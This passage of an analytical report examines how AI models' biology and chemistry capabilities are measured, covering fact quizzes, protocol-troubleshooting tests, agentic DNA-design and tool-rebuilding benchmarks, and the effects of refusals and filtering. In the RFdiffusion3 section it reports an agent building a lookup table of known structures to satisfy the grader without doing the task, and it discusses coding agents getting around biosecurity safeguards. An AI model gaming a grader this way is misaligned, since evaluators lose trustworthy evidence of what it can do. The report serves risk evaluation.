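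Another result from O'Brien and colleagues suggests that this happened quite often. Besides their ordinary model, they trained versions from scratch on data filtered to remove texts about hazardous biology. This filtering should not affect a model's ability to use surface cues, such as the length of an answer. But under the stricter filter, accuracy fell from 73% to 49% on the 405 shortcut questions and from 43% to 35% on the other 868. In both groups, the model lost about half of its advantage over guessing, so answering the "shortcut" questions does depend at least partly on knowledge of biology.

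The filtered models might instead have had less practice with multiple-choice questions, because the filter could have removed exam papers too. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by giving the ordinary model and a version trained with the milder filter nearly 99,000 extra multiple-choice documents, with anything hazardous removed. Both gained only about two points on the 868 questions, and the gap between them remained.

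For troubleshooting, the nearest equivalent is VCT-v2, an updated edition of the virology test that SecureBio describes as more resistant to shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both editions, and its predecessor GPT-6 Astra scored about three points lower on each. If the shortcuts that SecureBio removed had inflated the old scores, the new scores should have been lower, so the inflation looks small for these two models. One reason may be that VCT asks the model to mark every correct statement, so it can't eliminate options until one is left.

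This is encouraging, but the check covered only two models from one developer. The scores could also be equal because the update made some questions clearer as well as harder to game, and the first change raised scores by as much as the second lowered them.

### Supplying the missing facts

Filtered models can also be used to study the opposite error, where a low score understates a model's usefulness. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from biology papers on the kinds of topic they had filtered out. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory, and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. They tested each model closed-book, with the question alone, and open-book, with the relevant passage in the prompt.

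The filtered models did poorly closed-book, but both they and the model trained on everything did well open-book. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and use them.

A low closed-book quiz score is good evidence that a filtered model doesn't hold the facts, but an inability argument based on that score doesn't cover the same model with a search tool, which could fetch many of them.

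O'Brien and colleagues point out that the user could run the same search, so the model may add little uplift. This argument is less convincing when the user doesn't know what to search for or can't follow a technical abstract. The student with four bands would think to look up the temperature at which primers attach only if she already suspected that the temperature was the problem.

The experiment can't settle that disagreement, because the researchers chose the passage. Neither a model nor a novice had to find it, recognise that it was relevant or reject misleading pages. The questions were also meant to be trivial for anyone with the abstract, so the open-book test mostly measures reading comprehension. By contrast, fixing a real experiment may mean combining several sources, none of which contains the answer.

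The models had only 6.9 billion parameters and no reasoning training, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training them once the ordinary version passed 50% on WMDP's biology section. A leading reasoning model would presumably use a supplied passage at least as well. It might also infer some missing facts from related ones, so that filtering would lower even its closed-book score by less, but these experiments didn't test that. A useful next test would give such a model the same questions with a live search tool instead of the passage. The difference between that score and its open-book score would measure how much the model loses by having to find the information itself.

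## Scores across model releases: fact questions against protocol troubleshooting

Developers publish a system card, a report on capabilities and safety tests, with most major releases. These cards now include several years of scores on fact quizzes and troubleshooting tests. If reasoning training made models better at practical problems without much improving their recall of facts, troubleshooting scores should have risen after late 2024 while quiz scores stayed roughly flat.

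OpenAI's system cards are the best place to check this because the company gave several of the same tests to successive models, including GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training although it came out after the first reasoning models. Ho and Berg found that few tests other than the public quizzes have results from more than one developer, which makes it harder to compare companies. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 covers long virology tasks, a test of creative biology and parts of LAB-Bench, and these tests only partly overlap with OpenAI's.

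The table therefore covers only OpenAI's models. The early rows come from OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), *Deep Research System Card* and *GPT-4.5 System Card*, and the later rows come from the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* and the cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.5. Deep research is an early version of o3 that OpenAI adapted for browsing the web. All figures are percentages, and a dash means there is no figure comparable with the rest of the column.

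| Model | Reasoning model? | WMDP biology | Virology, one correct option | Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | BioLP-Bench, short answer | ProtocolQA, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | No | – | 41 | – | about 20 | about 16 |
| o1 (Dec 2024) | Yes | 86 | 59 | 57 to 80 | 33–34 | 24 |
| Deep research (Feb 2025) | Yes | 87; 90 with browsing | 55–62 | 68–72 | above 38.4 | 27; 28 with browsing |
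| GPT-4.5 (Feb 2025) | No | 83–85 | 56 | 72 | 29 | 18 |
| o3 (Apr 2025) | Yes | not listed | above 40 | 63 to 80 | not listed | below 42, after a correction |
| ChatGPT agent (Jul 2025) | Yes | not listed | above 40 | 63 to 80 | not listed | below 42 |
| GPT-5.5 (Apr 2026) | Yes | not listed | – | below 80 | not listed | below 54 |
| Human experts | | none given | 40 | median 57; top fifth 63; consensus 80 | 38.4 | median 42; consensus 54 |

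The GPT-4o figures are later models' scores minus the leads over GPT-4o that OpenAI reported for them. BioLP-Bench is a published test with 800 questions about 11 laboratory protocols, in a format similar to open-ended ProtocolQA. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tacit-knowledge test and never published it. Its questions are meant to be obscure to anyone who hasn't worked in the field or tried the procedure.

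The table has no column for the original multiple-choice ProtocolQA. By June 2025, Ho and Berg considered the LAB-Bench sections that developers commonly use, including ProtocolQA, largely saturated. Yet OpenAI's models still scored below the median expert on open-ended versions of 108 of the same questions. A reader who saw only the multiple-choice results would have concluded that models had nearly mastered protocol troubleshooting.

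Several methods changed between releases. OpenAI ran WMDP on 1,520 biology questions, but the published biology section has 1,273, so its scores aren't exactly comparable with other people's. It reported the experts' consensus score on open-ended ProtocolQA as 57% in the o1 system card and 54% in later cards. It scored GPT-4o at 69% on the tacit-knowledge test by taking the consensus of ten answers to each question, which is more generous than marking single answers.

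The virology test changed most. Until mid-2025, OpenAI compared its models with a human average of 40% on questions with one correct option. The GPT-5.5 card instead uses 22.1%, the experts' score on VCT when they must select every correct statement. OpenAI probably switched to that marking rule, since its later cards call the test "multi-select". Beating the human baseline in 2025 is therefore not directly comparable to beating it in 2026.

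### What GPT-4.5 adds to the comparison

On WMDP, reasoning training made almost no visible difference. GPT-4.5 scored 83% before its safety training and 85% after it, o1 scored 86%, and deep research scored 87% without browsing. OpenAI stopped listing WMDP scores two months later, when it released o3.

The open-ended tests separated the models more clearly. On ProtocolQA, GPT-4.5 scored only about two points higher than GPT-4o, while o1 scored eight points higher. On BioLP-Bench, o1 was four or five points ahead of GPT-4.5. Newer training data seems unlikely to explain o1's lead, since GPT-4.5 came out almost three months after o1.

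But the multiple-choice troubleshooting tests hardly fit the theory. On the virology test, o1 scored 18 points higher than GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5 scored 15 points higher without any reasoning training. On the tacit-knowledge test, GPT-4.5 tied with the better deep research result. So reasoning models pulled ahead mainly on questions where they had to write the answer, and much less on multiple-choice questions, even those about failed experiments.

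o1's small lead on the multiple-choice tests is a little surprising, because Raman and colleagues found that reasoning models benefit more than other models from seeing the answer options. The small lead also means that exploiting the options can't explain o1's advantage on the open-ended tests.

Two other results favour the reasoning models. OpenAI asked 46 biology experts to compare models' long written answers with good answers written by human experts using the internet. They judged o1's answer more accurate in 75% of comparisons and easier to carry out in 80%, while GPT-4o was roughly level with the humans. The o1 models also scored at least 11 points higher than GPT-4o on 50 open-ended questions based on problems that virologists and molecular biologists had met in their careers. Neither result includes GPT-4.5, so part of the gain may not have come from reasoning.

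How flat the quiz scores look also depends on whether gains are measured in points or as a share of remaining errors. From GPT-4.5 to deep research without browsing, WMDP rose by two points and open-ended ProtocolQA by nine. But GPT-4.5 had only 15 points left to gain on WMDP, compared with 82 on ProtocolQA. Deep research removed 13% of the remaining errors on WMDP and 11% on ProtocolQA, so by this measure the two scores improved by similar proportions.

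Comparing odds gives a different result. The ratio of right to wrong answers rose by 18% on WMDP and by 69% on ProtocolQA. There is no neutral way to compare progress near the top of one scale with progress near the bottom of another, so a chart of raw percentages exaggerates the contrast, though some of it may be real.

The six-point gap between o1 and GPT-4.5 on ProtocolQA is also small. It amounts to six or seven of the 108 questions, and it might have been smaller or larger with a different set of questions. OpenAI's published confidence intervals don't account for this because the company calculates them by resampling a model's attempts at the same questions. It acknowledges that this method can understate the uncertainty on small tests.

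The early scores are therefore consistent with a modest advantage for reasoning models in open-ended troubleshooting. They don't support the stronger claim that practical ability rose sharply while factual knowledge didn't change.

### Other differences between the models

OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models or the contents of their training data, and either could affect scores as much as reasoning. The cards allow rough estimates for some other differences.

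Web access can also affect scores. Browsing raised deep research's score by three points on WMDP, four on the tacit-knowledge test and one on open-ended ProtocolQA. On the tacit-knowledge test, it raised o3's score by seven points but didn't change the smaller o4-mini's. Most of these effects are small, but several are as large as the gaps between releases.

Browsing can also inflate a score. When OpenAI released o3, it reported 43% on open-ended ProtocolQA for a version that could browse and had not been trained to refuse. This was the first sign of a model passing the median expert, though only just. Three months later, in the card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI lowered the same model's score after further work to remove contamination, meaning cases where the model could find material about the test itself online. All the models were then below the median expert.

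Refusal training makes an even bigger difference. Developers often test a "helpful-only" version of a model, which they train to comply with unsafe requests so that refusals don't hide its abilities. In SecureBio's results for o3 and GPT-5, which OpenAI published in its GPT-5 card, the helpful-only versions unexpectedly mostly scored lower than the public ones.

| Model | VCT, all questions | VCT, text only | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | World-Class Biology |
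|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 42.0 | 44.8 | 58.3 | 49.2 | 44.1 |
| o3, helpful-only | – | 40.4 | 46.0 | 41.1 | 47.3 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 41.4 | 46.0 | 53.7 | 48.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-5 (thinking), helpful-only | 37.7 | 40.6 | 42.9 | 48.2 | 46.6 |
| Grok 4 | – | 45.8 | 51.4 | 51.7 | 37.4 |
| Human experts, on questions chosen for them | 22.6 | – | 30.8 | 32.4 | – |

SecureBio built the non-public Human Pathogen and Molecular Biology tests the same way as VCT. The first covers practical knowledge for working with dangerous pathogens, and the second covers general laboratory work with molecules and cells. For World-Class Biology, very experienced biologists provided problems that only a few scientists could answer.

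On the Human Pathogen test, the helpful-only versions scored 11 and 12 points lower than the public ones. SecureBio saw few or no refusals on these tests, so the gap must come mostly from other differences in the models' final training. If final training can change a score that much, a similar gap between a reasoning model and an older one is weak evidence that reasoning caused it.

Images have a fairly small effect on VCT scores, even though about two-thirds of the questions include one. GPT-5 scored 4.6 points higher on the text-only questions than on the full set, and o3 scored 2.8 points higher.

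### VCT and the experts

VCT is the clearest case of models outscoring specialists on questions about practical work. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, even though they could use the internet, as Ho and Berg note. In SecureBio's runs for OpenAI, o3 scored 42.0%, nearly twice as much. SecureBio concluded that o3, GPT-5 and the other models in that comparison did appreciably better than most of the experts who had taken its tests.

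VCT gives no credit for a partly right answer, so a doubled score does not necessarily mean twice the expertise. If every question had five independent statements, a score of 22.1% would correspond to judging 74% of statements correctly, and 42% would correspond to 84%. The model is still clearly ahead, but the difference in expertise seems smaller than the difference in scores.

Scores also vary with who runs the test. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) lists accuracies on VCT's text-only questions of 60% for the version of Grok 4 that xAI sells to developers and 71% for the version it offers on the web. SecureBio got 45.8% for Grok 4 on those questions. xAI compared its figures with the experts' 22.1% and called the performance superhuman, but it didn't say which answer format it had used. If that format was easier than the one SecureBio gave the virologists, the comparison isn't valid. SecureBio's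 lower score would still put Grok 4 well above the experts.

VCT can't easily show how much of this came from reasoning. All the models in SecureBio's table are reasoning models, and SecureBio's chart shows VCT scores rising since late 2023, both before and after reasoning models arrived.

### Protocols that are not on the internet

The weakness that OpenAI ran into with o3 and ProtocolQA affects any test built from published protocols. The correct version may be in a model's training data, or the model may find it while browsing, and then it only has to spot the difference. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced TroubleshootingBench, which avoids this problem. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to report results on it.

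OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates in fields such as genetics and microbiology to write out protocols they had used themselves. Anyone whose protocol came from a publication had to change several steps substantially. Each scientist then wrote three questions per protocol, adding a subtle or realistic mistake and describing the failed result. By contrast, OpenAI calls the errors planted in ProtocolQA "egregious". After other experts had reviewed the questions, the test had 52 protocols and 156 questions, all with written answers.

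In the yeast example, a TroubleshootingBench writer could have the student pipette the enzyme straight from the freezer without mixing it, so that some tubes get almost none. Her written protocol looks fine, and the model has to infer the error in her technique from the inconsistent results.

Twelve other scientists with doctorates took the test, and OpenAI uses the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%, as its threshold. The test is demanding if four out of five specialists can't get much more than a third of it right. But with only 12 people, the threshold depends on the scores of two or three of them. GPT-5 scored one percentage point higher than o3, a difference of one or two questions.

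Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss before OpenAI released it for anyone to download. It did very well on long written questions and tacit knowledge but fell far short of human experts at debugging protocols. They then trained a version to estimate the worst a skilled attacker could do with the model. That version still didn't reach the expert baseline for debugging, even though some of the training targeted this weakness. They also had many copies answer each tacit-knowledge question and took the most common answer, but this didn't raise the score. If the errors had been random, voting should have removed some of them, so the model probably lacked something the questions required.

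GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster model from May 2026, got very different results on two tests of practical knowledge. On the multiple-choice tacit-knowledge test, it scored just above the experts' consensus of 80% if refusals and evasive answers count as correct, and below 80% if they don't. On TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI found that it scored below the 36.4% threshold and below every model it was compared with. A developer could therefore cite a test of hands-on knowledge to call this model either roughly expert or clearly below expert.

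Some researchers have started to collect real errors. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LabCompiler*, combined 2,000 protocols containing planted defects, such as a missing step or an amount that changes halfway through, with faulty protocols by student teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. A system has to find and repair the defect without any suggested fixes. It must also leave the rest of the protocol alone, which is useful because a model that rewrites everything might remove the error but introduce others. The paper's repair system did better than leading language models used alone.

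### Mixed movement in late 2026

GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on VCT, 19 points higher than o3 did some 19 months earlier. Among the other question tests, SecureBio found a modest improvement over earlier models on the Human Pathogen test, but lower scores on the Molecular Biology test and World-Class Biology. It described the result as continued strong performance without consistent improvement.

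The same thing had happened between o3 and GPT-5, when the World-Class Biology score rose by 3.5 points, VCT hardly moved, and the Human Pathogen and Molecular Biology scores fell by 4.6 and 1.2 points.

Chance could explain much of this. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 3 points higher on VCT than GPT-6 Astra, a difference of about ten questions out of 322. When SecureBio ran World-Class Biology ten times on GPT-5, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Averaging ten runs removes most of that variation, but the average still depends on which questions happened to be written for the test.

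Refusals can also distort the comparison. SecureBio corrects its scores for refusals, so two models that refuse different questions are in effect scored on different tests. If a model refuses mostly the hardest questions, its corrected score will be too high.

Another possible explanation is that the tests draw on different abilities. World-Class Biology depends heavily on rare knowledge. SecureBio once picked ten of its questions that called for a thorough literature search and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent, which could browse, answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. When SecureBio gave the same agent 15 hard VCT questions, it failed them as o3 had, even with browsing. So a model that was better at working through problems but recalled fewer obscure papers might score higher on VCT and lower on World-Class Biology than its predecessor. However, scores also fell on the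 Molecular Biology test, which is about practical work too, and that counts against this explanation.

Training emphasis may also affect scores. GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI's life sciences version of GPT-5.5, matched or beat the general model on every listed biology test except the virology troubleshooting test, VCT. OpenAI had expected that exception because it hadn't trained the model specifically on virology. Troubleshooting skill in one branch of biology evidently doesn't carry over fully to another, so an evaluator who relied on VCT alone could misjudge a model with a different specialty.

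These results suggest that small differences of a few points between recent models shouldn't be given much weight, whichever model scores higher. They are not good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is less useful in a molecular biology laboratory than earlier models.

### Are the troubleshooting tests filling up too?

When Ho and Berg reviewed the field in June 2025, VCT was the only widely used public test that models had not largely saturated. By December 2026 the leading VCT scores were close together. On SecureBio's chart, four test versions of GPT-6.2 Astra scored between about 59% and 62%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored about the same.

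All-or-nothing marking makes a score of 61% look further from the maximum than it is. With five statements per question, 61% corresponds to judging about 91% of statements correctly. Experts sometimes disagree about practical advice, and a model with perfect judgement would lose the whole question whenever it disagreed with the answer key on one statement. If 5% of the statements in the key were debatable enough for that to happen, the highest attainable score would be about 77%. Nobody has published an estimate of the highest attainable score for VCT, so it isn't possible to tell whether the bunching is saturation or a temporary plateau.

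The tacit-knowledge test is closer to its limit. GPT-4.5 scored 72% in February 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.7% in April 2026. OpenAI runs GPT-5.5 Pro with far more computing power per question than GPT-5.5. Its score is just above the experts' consensus, so the best model has now matched or beaten every human score on the test.

Low scores have lasted longest on open-ended ProtocolQA. Every model in the GPT-5.5 card still scored below the experts' 54%, more than a year after reasoning models scored close to 90% on WMDP. Models may still struggle to find a fault without answer options. The grading may also be strict, since even the experts' consensus answers earned only 54%, and a sensible repair that differs from the one in the key may get no credit.

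OpenAI still uses these tests. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), from the end of October, has sections on open-ended ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench and multi-select virology. OpenAI has also begun to ask other kinds of question. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, in which the model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that the result will support a given hypothesis. Seven academics supplied 21 results that they had not yet made public, so a model can't have memorised them. Laboratory results are also a better answer key than expert opinion. But with 21 results, the test can detect only large differences between models.

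### Chemistry

There is much less evidence on chemistry. xAI reports that Grok 4 scored 83% on WMDP's chemistry section in the developer version and 85% in the web version, or 77% and 80% after correction for guessing. The uncorrected scores are a few points below Grok 4's 87% and 88% on the biology section, and high enough that it will soon be hard to tell new models apart by their quiz results. xAI responded to the model's strong chemical knowledge by adding filters for requests related to chemical weapons.

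There is no published series of chemistry scores like the one for biology. OpenAI ran WMDP's chemistry section on o1, deep research and GPT-4.5 but left the scores out of the system cards. Without them, readers can't check whether reasoning training raised scores more in chemistry than in biology. It may well have, because chemistry questions more often involve a calculation or a chain of inferences from a molecule's structure.

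The closest thing to a chemistry reasoning test in these cards is a set of biochemistry problems that OpenAI gave to GPT-5.5. The set includes predicting a reaction's product and tracing how electrons move during the reaction, but also biological tasks such as working out evolutionary relationships from DNA. GPT-5.5 scored 32.3% and its predecessor, GPT-5.4, scored 31.0%, so on this test, at least, models still have a lot of room to improve.

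Both of those are reasoning models, so comparing them can't show what reasoning training did. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI says runs with roughly ten times the computing budget of GPT-5.5, scored 39.3%, seven points higher. Zhao and colleagues found that longer thinking did little for the recall of facts, so a gain of this size is consistent with the idea that reasoning helps with such problems. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from one comparison on a mixed test.

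OpenAI decided in advance that a jump of 30 points between models on this set would call for further investigation. But if each release is compared only with the last one, scores could rise from 31% to 90% in steps of ten points without triggering an investigation. OpenAI made a similar point about biology when it released ChatGPT agent, writing that increases that look minor in isolation can together move a model across a threshold.

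Outside testers have also looked at chemistry. For o1, biosecurity and chemistry experts from Signature Science, a national-security contractor, assessed 34 scenarios about novel chemical and biological threats, rating 22 as medium risk and 12 as low. They found that o1 gave no significant help with feasible new designs beyond what existing resources offered. OpenAI didn't separate the chemical scenarios from the biological ones. OpenAI also gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to o3 for testing that included chemical and biological risks, but the o3 card contains no chemistry scores from that work.

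None of these cards includes a practical chemistry test equivalent to VCT or TroubleshootingBench. A harmless question would be easy to write. For example, a student trying to grow large copper sulphate crystals gets a fine powder, and the model has to suggest cooling the solution more slowly. OpenAI says it concentrates on biology because the potential harm is greater, and it uses the biology results as indicators for its combined biological and chemical category.

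That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it assumes that a model's progress in troubleshooting biology predicts its progress in chemistry. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 fell behind GPT-5.5 in virology even though it matched or beat it on the other biology tests, so the assumption needs checking. There is no practical chemistry result yet to compare with a score of 85% on WMDP's chemistry section, so how well that score predicts practical ability is unknown.

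## Agents given long biology tasks

In an agentic task, a model has to keep working until it has a finished product, whereas in a troubleshooting test it only has to name the fault. Success in the agentic task therefore depends on whether the model can avoid or repair mistakes along the way, which a quiz doesn't measure.

Suppose each step goes right with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *n* steps go right with probability p^n. At 95% reliability per step, an agent gets through twenty steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. If it catches and repairs a share *r* of its mistakes, the chance rises to

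[p + (1 − p)r]^n,

which is 60% if it repairs half of them and 82% if it repairs four-fifths.

An agent that never corrected a mistake but got each step right 99% of the time would also finish 82% of the time. So a gain of four points per step can more than double the success rate on a long task, and a quiz can understate this progress because four points would be easy to overlook when quiz scores are already high. Two models with the same quiz score could also differ greatly in how well they notice their own mistakes.

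Real mistakes aren't independent, and this can help an agent finish more tasks. A model that gets every step right on half of its tasks and 90% of steps right on the other half averages 95% per step. It finishes 56% of twenty-step tasks, compared with 36% if its mistakes were independent, because many of its mistakes fall in tasks it would have failed anyway. A tester can't tell from the average score whether a model's mistakes are clustered this way.

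### ABC-Bench

SecureBio's *ABC-Bench*, presented at ICML in 2026, has three tasks. In the first, the agent designs short DNA fragments that a supplier could make and that join into a given longer sequence. In the second, it writes a program that makes a pipetting robot join DNA fragments. The third is a DNA-design task for which nobody has published a method. The agents had programming tools for all three tasks and web search for two. Software graded their submissions. Eight models each attempted every task ten times.

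SecureBio gave the same tasks to biologists who had a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of work with DNA, and at least two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours per task, could not use AI, and spent 175 hours in all. The scores below are means on a scale from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and exclude refused attempts.

| | Fragment design | Robot program | Task with no published method |
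|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71 (refused over half) | 0.93 | refused over 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 (refused over half) | 1.00 | refused all |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (refused over half) | 0.90 | refused all |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 0.73 | refused all |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
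| Experts | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Every model with a usable score beat the median expert on every task. The models did best on the two tasks that draw on published protocols and documentation, and worst on the third, which doesn't. SecureBio concludes that they apply established methods at the level of human experts but are weaker at conceptual leaps. That conclusion relies on scores from only four models on the third task, because the other four refused nearly everything.

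Beating the median expert is also easier than it sounds. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.75 on fragment design, which put it at the 58th percentile, so it beat seven of the 12 experts who did that task. The other five scored about as high or higher, for a combined total of at least 3.75. The experts averaged 0.33, so all 12 scores add up to only about 4, and the seven that Kimi K2.5 beat must have scored zero or very close to it. The median expert was among those seven, and an agent could have beaten that person with a design that met a single criterion.

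This split suggests that many of the experts had trouble with the format. Biologists normally design fragments by hand or with a dedicated tool, but here they had to write code, and *ABC-Bench* acknowledges that this may have held them back. The five who coped scored 0.75 or more, and the weaker models scored roughly the same. It would be fairer to say that on fragment design the models matched biologists who could program well, and that the best models probably did somewhat better.

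Refusals make the models hard to compare. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score on fragment design covers less than half of its attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored far lower than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which refused nothing, but part of that drop may come from which versions of the task Sonnet 4.6 did not refuse.

Even the two tasks with few missing scores, fragment design and robot programming, rank the models differently. Across the eight models, the correlation between their scores is about −0.15. Eight models are too few to establish that the two skills are unrelated, particularly with so many refusals. But if scores on one agentic molecular biology task can't predict scores on another from the same benchmark, multiple-choice quiz scores probably can't predict either very precisely.

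The robot scores also varied a lot from run to run. Claude Sonnet 4's mean of 0.51 has a standard error of 0.14 over ten runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.44. The scale ends at 1, so some runs scored near 1 and others near 0. A program that doesn't start earns little credit even if its biology is right.

### The robot runs in a laboratory

SecureBio tested whether a good robot program leads to correctly assembled DNA. It used OpenAI's o4-mini-high, one of the leading models at the time, with a real pipetting robot and a commercial kit that includes harmless test DNA. A person gave the model the kit's instructions and webcam photographs of the robot's deck, and told it what each well held and how concentrated the DNA was. The model had to work out the volumes and write the program.

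The person loaded each program without changing it. If it didn't compile, they pasted the error message back and asked for a correction. The most common errors were wrong labware names and wrong commands for the robot's gripper, and the model consistently fixed them after being given the message once. In all three experiments the program then ran to the end, and sequencing confirmed that the DNA had joined correctly.

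This success rate was higher than in simulation. SecureBio's explanation is that the agent didn't always test its program in the available simulator, while the person in the laboratory kept returning errors until none were left. In terms of the formula above, the person raised *r*. A score from an agent working alone can therefore understate how much the same model helps a user who can run a program and copy an error message, which takes little skill.

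Three successes are weak evidence that the procedure is reliable, because one that works half the time would succeed three times in a row one time in eight. The kit was also an easy test, because its maker designed the control DNA to assemble. People did the work before and after the robot's part, such as loading the deck and putting the finished DNA into bacteria. The robot replaced some of the physical skill that a novice would lack, but that helps only people who have one.

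ABC-Bench and the long virology tasks in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 test a model alone, so they also leave out the user. A model might complete a task that a novice would never think to give it, or produce a file that a novice couldn't use.

### Rebuilding biological AI tools

Biosecurity specialists used to separate two kinds of AI risk. Language models might "raise the floor" by making knowledge accessible to novices, and specialised biological models might "raise the ceiling" for experts. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, argues that coding agents could let people get around safeguards by modifying the specialised tools or building their own. Fact quizzes measure almost none of this ability, which is mostly software engineering and machine learning.

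For *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a team from the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio asked four agents to rebuild three published tools. ProteinMPNN suggests a sequence of amino acids for a protein of a given shape. RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three, generates new protein shapes. The third, which the team doesn't name because it is a commercial product, designs drug-like molecules. Each agent got the training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor and no internet access. In half of the runs it also got the full paper describing the tool, and in the other half only the abstract.

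The score is the rebuilt tool's result on one chosen measure as a percentage of the original's, so 100% means the two results are equal. The table gives the mean of three attempts with the full paper.

| Agent | Molecule designer | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7 | 109.5 | 22.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5 | 90.5 | 99.6 (looked up known structures) |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2 | 92.0 | 0.0 |
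| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 99.9 | 76.7 | 18.2 |

Only Claude Opus 5 beat the published version of ProteinMPNN. But when the researchers ran the tool's original training code under the same 12-hour limit, it reached 89% of the published performance, and three of the four agents beat that. Each attempt at ProteinMPNN cost about $19 on average, including computing.

The agents may have remembered some of the answer. A model that screened the transcripts found clear or suggestive signs of recall in 17 of the 24 ProteinMPNN attempts, compared with 3 of 24 for the molecule designer, whose code has never been public. Word-for-word overlap with the original code was low, averaging at most 6.3% for any agent and condition. Muthupandiyan and colleagues call this moderate evidence of memorisation and can't say how much it helped.

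The scores on the RFdiffusion3 task are misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to match the original tool, but it had built a lookup table that returned known protein structures, and 86% to 98% of its output was nearly identical to entries in a public database. Claude Opus 5's two best attempts scored about 60%, but almost none of the proteins contained a beta sheet, a flat structure found in 98 of 100 proteins from the original tool. The researchers counted no attempt as a clear success. They note that the original code scored zero in 12 hours, so the task may have been impossible in the time allowed.

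Scores on agentic tests can therefore be inflated too, because a model can satisfy the grading program without doing the task. The researchers found the lookup tables because they examined the proteins as well as the score.

SecureBio reports that a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the ReproBAIT tasks. If the lowest score came from a properly trained copy of RFdiffusion3, the model did something no agent managed in the original study. The score alone can't establish this, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 105% on RFdiffusion3 in two of its attempts without building the tool.

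Even a real match with a tool covers only part of what the tool does. For RFdiffusion3, the team scored the generation of free-standing proteins but not the tool's main advance, designing proteins around other molecules. For the molecule designer, the team scored whether the output was chemically valid, which does not show that a molecule does anything useful. The agents also received clean training data, and assembling that data is a large part of building such a tool.

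### Reading raw results

Experimenters spend much of their day looking at messy results, which the troubleshooting tests mostly leave out. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026 to fill this gap, with 100 tasks that use raw data from routine experiments. OpenAI notes that benchmarks built from the figures in scientific papers can miss the ambiguity of everyday work, since scientists choose the clearest images to publish.

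OpenAI assembled the tasks with Ligo, an enzyme-design company. According to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese technology report, agents receive gel images, plates of bacterial colonies, microscope pictures and instrument readings. They must interpret the data, spot errors and judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion. At a high reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%.

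The failures are quite basic. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to use a gel to pick a bacterial colony. It correctly identified two patterns of bands, but it matched them to the wrong samples and chose the wrong colony. In another, it had to count the colonies on a plate. It missed some and counted some empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high. Because these mistakes partly cancel, the 12% error understates how badly the model read the plate.

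The student with four bands on her gel needs the gel read correctly before troubleshooting can begin. A model that could explain four bands would still mislead her if it counted three or read the wrong lane. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, outscored every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of four tests of difficult biology questions, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Yet it earned less than half of the points on OpenAI's routine tasks.

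The gap between the two OpenAI models is also large, at 23 points. Successive models often differ by only a few points on the question tests, so BioBasicsBench can still measure progress that those tests barely detect. It is too new for anyone to know whether a higher score means more success in laboratory work, and OpenAI cautions that a higher score doesn't make a model's judgement reliable in a laboratory.

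### Choosing the next experiment

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, tests how agents decide what to do after reading results. Its 20 tasks come from the private records of drug-discovery and genomics laboratories. In each task, the agent gets everything the laboratory knew at a certain moment and has to commit to the next step. A grader compares its choice with the laboratory's decision, using 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria.

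GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When the researchers added a one-sentence hint, the agents showed that they had the knowledge they needed. This bears on the value of quizzes because a quiz question works much like a hint about which knowledge is relevant, while an agent given a folder of records has to work that out for itself.

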